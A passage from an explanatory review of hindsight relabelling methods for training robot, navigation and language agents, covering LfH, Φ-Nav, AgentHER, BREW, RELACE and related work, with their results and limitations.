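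HIR trains the model to imitate the relabelled answers. It also uses a contrastive loss, which makes each answer less likely for the other questions and instructions in the batch, so that the model does not respond to all of them in the same way. But this loss does not use the instruction that the answer failed to follow. Another term encourages varied outputs, to keep the model from settling on one kind of answer too early. On 12 reasoning tasks, HIR beat PPO by 11.2% and a method that imitates only correct answers by 32.6%.

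### What the robot did instead

No script can label most of what a robot does, so Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, labelled the robot's attempts with a model that takes video as input. They trained vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, on tasks that the robot could barely do at first.

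Their method, LfH, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO runs the policy several times on the same instruction and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If all eight runs in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing. LfH adds a second update for every group with an average reward below 0.8, which includes groups with up to six successes out of eight. Lower limits of 0.1 and 0.5 worked less well. The update has three steps:

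1. The program picks one failed run at random. A vision-language model watches the video, with a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction for what the robot did. It can answer "Nothing" if the robot did not touch anything.
2. The same model judges all eight runs against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
3. The policy trains on the eight runs as if the new instruction had been the command.

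LfH imitates relabelled successes and also makes runs that fail the new instruction less likely under that instruction. It keeps the ordinary update for the commanded instruction, which penalises failed runs whenever another run in the group succeeds. If every run fails, the commanded instruction provides no training signal, whereas GCSL-NF rates every failure.

To guard against the worst error in the cup example, the program keeps the original reward if the new instruction matches the commanded one, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This check could still miss a paraphrase.

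In a simulated task, "close the microwave", the robot never succeeded at first. With GRPO its success rate stayed at zero, while with LfH it reached 60% by training step 60 and later 94%. On four sets of simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, LfH matched GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps, while GRPO took about 30. On a physical arm, LfH raised the success rate from 0% to 56% with 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO, though each method had only one training run.

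The gains depended on matching instructions to behaviour. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups, success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%. Imitation alone also did badly. On one set of tasks, a version of HIR adapted to robots reached 1.5% after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH.

The video model sometimes describes actions that did not happen. When the robot failed to put a wine bottle in a bowl, for example, the model relabelled the attempt "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option made learning less efficient, but Xu and colleagues did not report how often the labels were wrong.

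They did examine a bias that arises because the robot chose its actions for the original instruction, not the new one. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the original, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Over long attempts this product nearly vanishes, with a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹². LfH corrects each step separately, which leaves some bias but keeps training stable. The exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

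Training on whatever the robot happens to do could also strengthen a habit. The physical robot often grasped a roll of tape regardless of the instruction, and LfH relabelled those attempts with instructions about tape. The robot still learned its actual task, putting a green container in a bowl. In the microwave task, the robot kept handling a mug at first, but by the end of training it no longer did this when told to close the door.

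Xu and colleagues also compared sample attempts from step 40. The robot trained with GRPO repeated much the same failure, while the attempts under LfH were more varied. They judged variety by eye rather than measuring it, and they did not test whether relabelling favoured lucky outcomes. They note that LfH has little to learn from if the attempts are repetitive.

### Describing the whole route

A written instruction can describe the agent's route as well as its destination. In the corridor, a step left is a poor way to reach cell 4, but it is correct when the instruction is "go left one cell, then right to cell 4". *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies this idea to agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings.

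In their method, Φ-Nav, a vision-language model watches the agent's route and writes directions for it, with one human-written example as a guide to style. The agent then trains on

L = L_expert + λ L_hindsight

The first term uses the original directions and trains the agent to act as an expert would have at each point on its route. The second term clones the agent's own actions under the new directions. The instruction the agent failed to follow therefore still contributes to training through the expert's corrections, but no term marks the agent's own actions as bad.

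The weight λ is the check on the new directions. A model that compares images with text scores how well the video matches the directions as a whole and how well it matches the landmarks in them, such as a kitchen counter. λ is the average of the two scores, so the program keeps doubtful directions but gives them less weight. Neither score depends on the order of the video frames, so the check does not measure whether the agent passed the landmarks in the order described. Kim and colleagues suggest matching the sequence as future work.

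Φ-Nav raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%. On a second dataset, with longer and more detailed directions, the gain was only about one percentage point. Success on the first dataset fell to 58.6% with λ fixed at 1 and to 59.1% with λ fixed at 0.1, which suggests the check helps. But λ averaged about 0.3, and Kim and colleagues did not try a fixed weight near that value, so part of the gain may come from a better average weight. They did not test whether the agent's routes became less varied.

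### How often the labels are wrong

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, measured label errors directly, for language agents that use websites and software tools. One language model writes a new request that the failed run would satisfy, and a second, separately trained model has to agree. Three human annotators then judged samples of the accepted labels. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter agent on web tasks that it had not trained on:

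| Check on the new request | Wrong labels | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| One model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |

Training only on successful runs gave 17.8%. The advantage of two models over one is uncertain, because the error rates come from only about 4 wrong labels out of 137 and 10 out of 169. Strict checking also throws away good data, since the annotators accepted 39% of the labels the filter rejected.

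Accurate labels seem to matter less here than for LfH. The agent reached 20.4% even with random requests attached to the runs, more than it reached with successful runs alone.

AgentHER also learns from the missed instruction in a second stage of training, where it learns to prefer the run paired with its new instruction over the same run paired with the original one. Without this stage, success fell by 2.5 points. The method resembles GCSL-NF, which also evaluates each attempt twice, but AgentHER does not measure how close the run came to fulfilling the original instruction.

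To check for narrowing, Ding sorted the requests into 18 kinds of task. The relabelled data covered 14 of them, and the successful runs covered 11. This comparison measures the variety of the training data, not of the trained agent's behaviour. In the first round, the data came from a different, weaker model. When the agent trained on its own failures for two more rounds, its success rate rose only to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of failures that yielded an acceptable label fell from 72% to 66%, because a better agent's remaining failures are on harder tasks.

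Easy goals can also crowd out difficult ones. An agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet may only manage to put a mug in the fridge. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, label each run with every goal it achieved, and they warn that simple instructions then dominate the data and may bias the agent towards trivial tasks. They therefore draw each example with a weight of

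(n/T)^α × n

where n is the number of actions that helped to reach the goal and T is the total number of actions. With α = 1, a run with eight useful actions out of ten is 16 times as likely to be drawn as one with two out of ten. The agent does not imitate the other actions, which removes many of the detours that GCSL would clone.

This method imitates relabelled runs using only goals that the agent achieved, and it mixes in demonstrations of the original tasks. It improved success on simulated household tasks by 8% to 32%.

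### Trying the new task again

The program in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* uses a language model to summarize a failed run and write a task that the same behaviour would have solved. It then runs the agent on that task from the beginning and grades the result. About half of the failures become successes this way, which accounts for the larger share of successes described earlier. The second run may also differ from the first, so it can reveal something new.

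BREW also learns from the remaining failures by taking notes on them, but it does not change the model's weights.

With BREW's best search method for improving the notes, relabelling had these effects on test success:

| Task | Without relabelling | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Using desktop software | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| Customer service with tools | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Editing spreadsheets | 46.8% | 48.5% |

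The notes came from only 20 or 30 training tasks per benchmark. Test success rose on all three benchmarks, but accuracy on the training tasks fell on two of them. Relabelling also slightly widened the range of topics in the notes, from 23 to 27 for desktop software. The paper does not measure whether the agent's behaviour became more or less varied.

*CoachSI* (2026) avoids doubtful labels by keeping only successful runs. A coach guides a robot through a task with a series of instructions. The program discards the runs that fail, so the robot learns nothing from them. In the remaining runs, it replaces the coach's instructions with the original one, so the labels are as reliable as the test for success.

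### Using the outcome only to assign credit

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses hindsight without training the agent to imitate a relabelled run. After each run, the program writes the final observation into the prompt as the target. It then computes how likely the agent's model was to produce each recorded action, with and without the outcome in the prompt. If "go to the fridge" has a probability of 0.2 under the original prompt and 0.3 once the prompt includes the outcome, the ratio of the second to the first is 1.5.

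The program divides each ratio by the run's average and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This gives a weight ρ, and the action's credit is

ργ^(T−t)R

where R is the final reward and T − t is the number of actions still to come. Suppose a successful run has three actions with ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their weights are 1.2, 1 and 0.8. With γ = 0.6, as in the experiments, and a reward of 1, their credits are 0.43, 0.60 and 0.80. The last action still gets the most credit, because the discount has a larger effect than the weights. The program then compares these credits with those of actions that other runs took in similar situations.

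If R is zero, every credit in the run is zero, whatever the weights. A failed run's actions can still become less likely when other runs at the same task succeed, so RELACE learns from missed instructions. But the hindsight scores cannot show which action in the failed run was at fault. If every run fails, the agent gets no reward signal, which is when LfH helps most.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE succeeded in 96.4% of simulated household tasks and 79.4% of online shopping tasks. GiGPO, a similar method without hindsight weights, reached 90.9% and 73.8%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because GiGPO used a discount of 0.95. In a separate test on the shopping tasks, weighting by the hindsight score without dividing it by the original score gave a success rate of 75.8%. The division helps correct for the fact that an action may score highly in hindsight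 because the agent was likely to take it anyway.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi say their weights measure relevance, not causal contribution. They did not test whether the weights favour lucky outcomes or whether the agent's behaviour became less varied during training.
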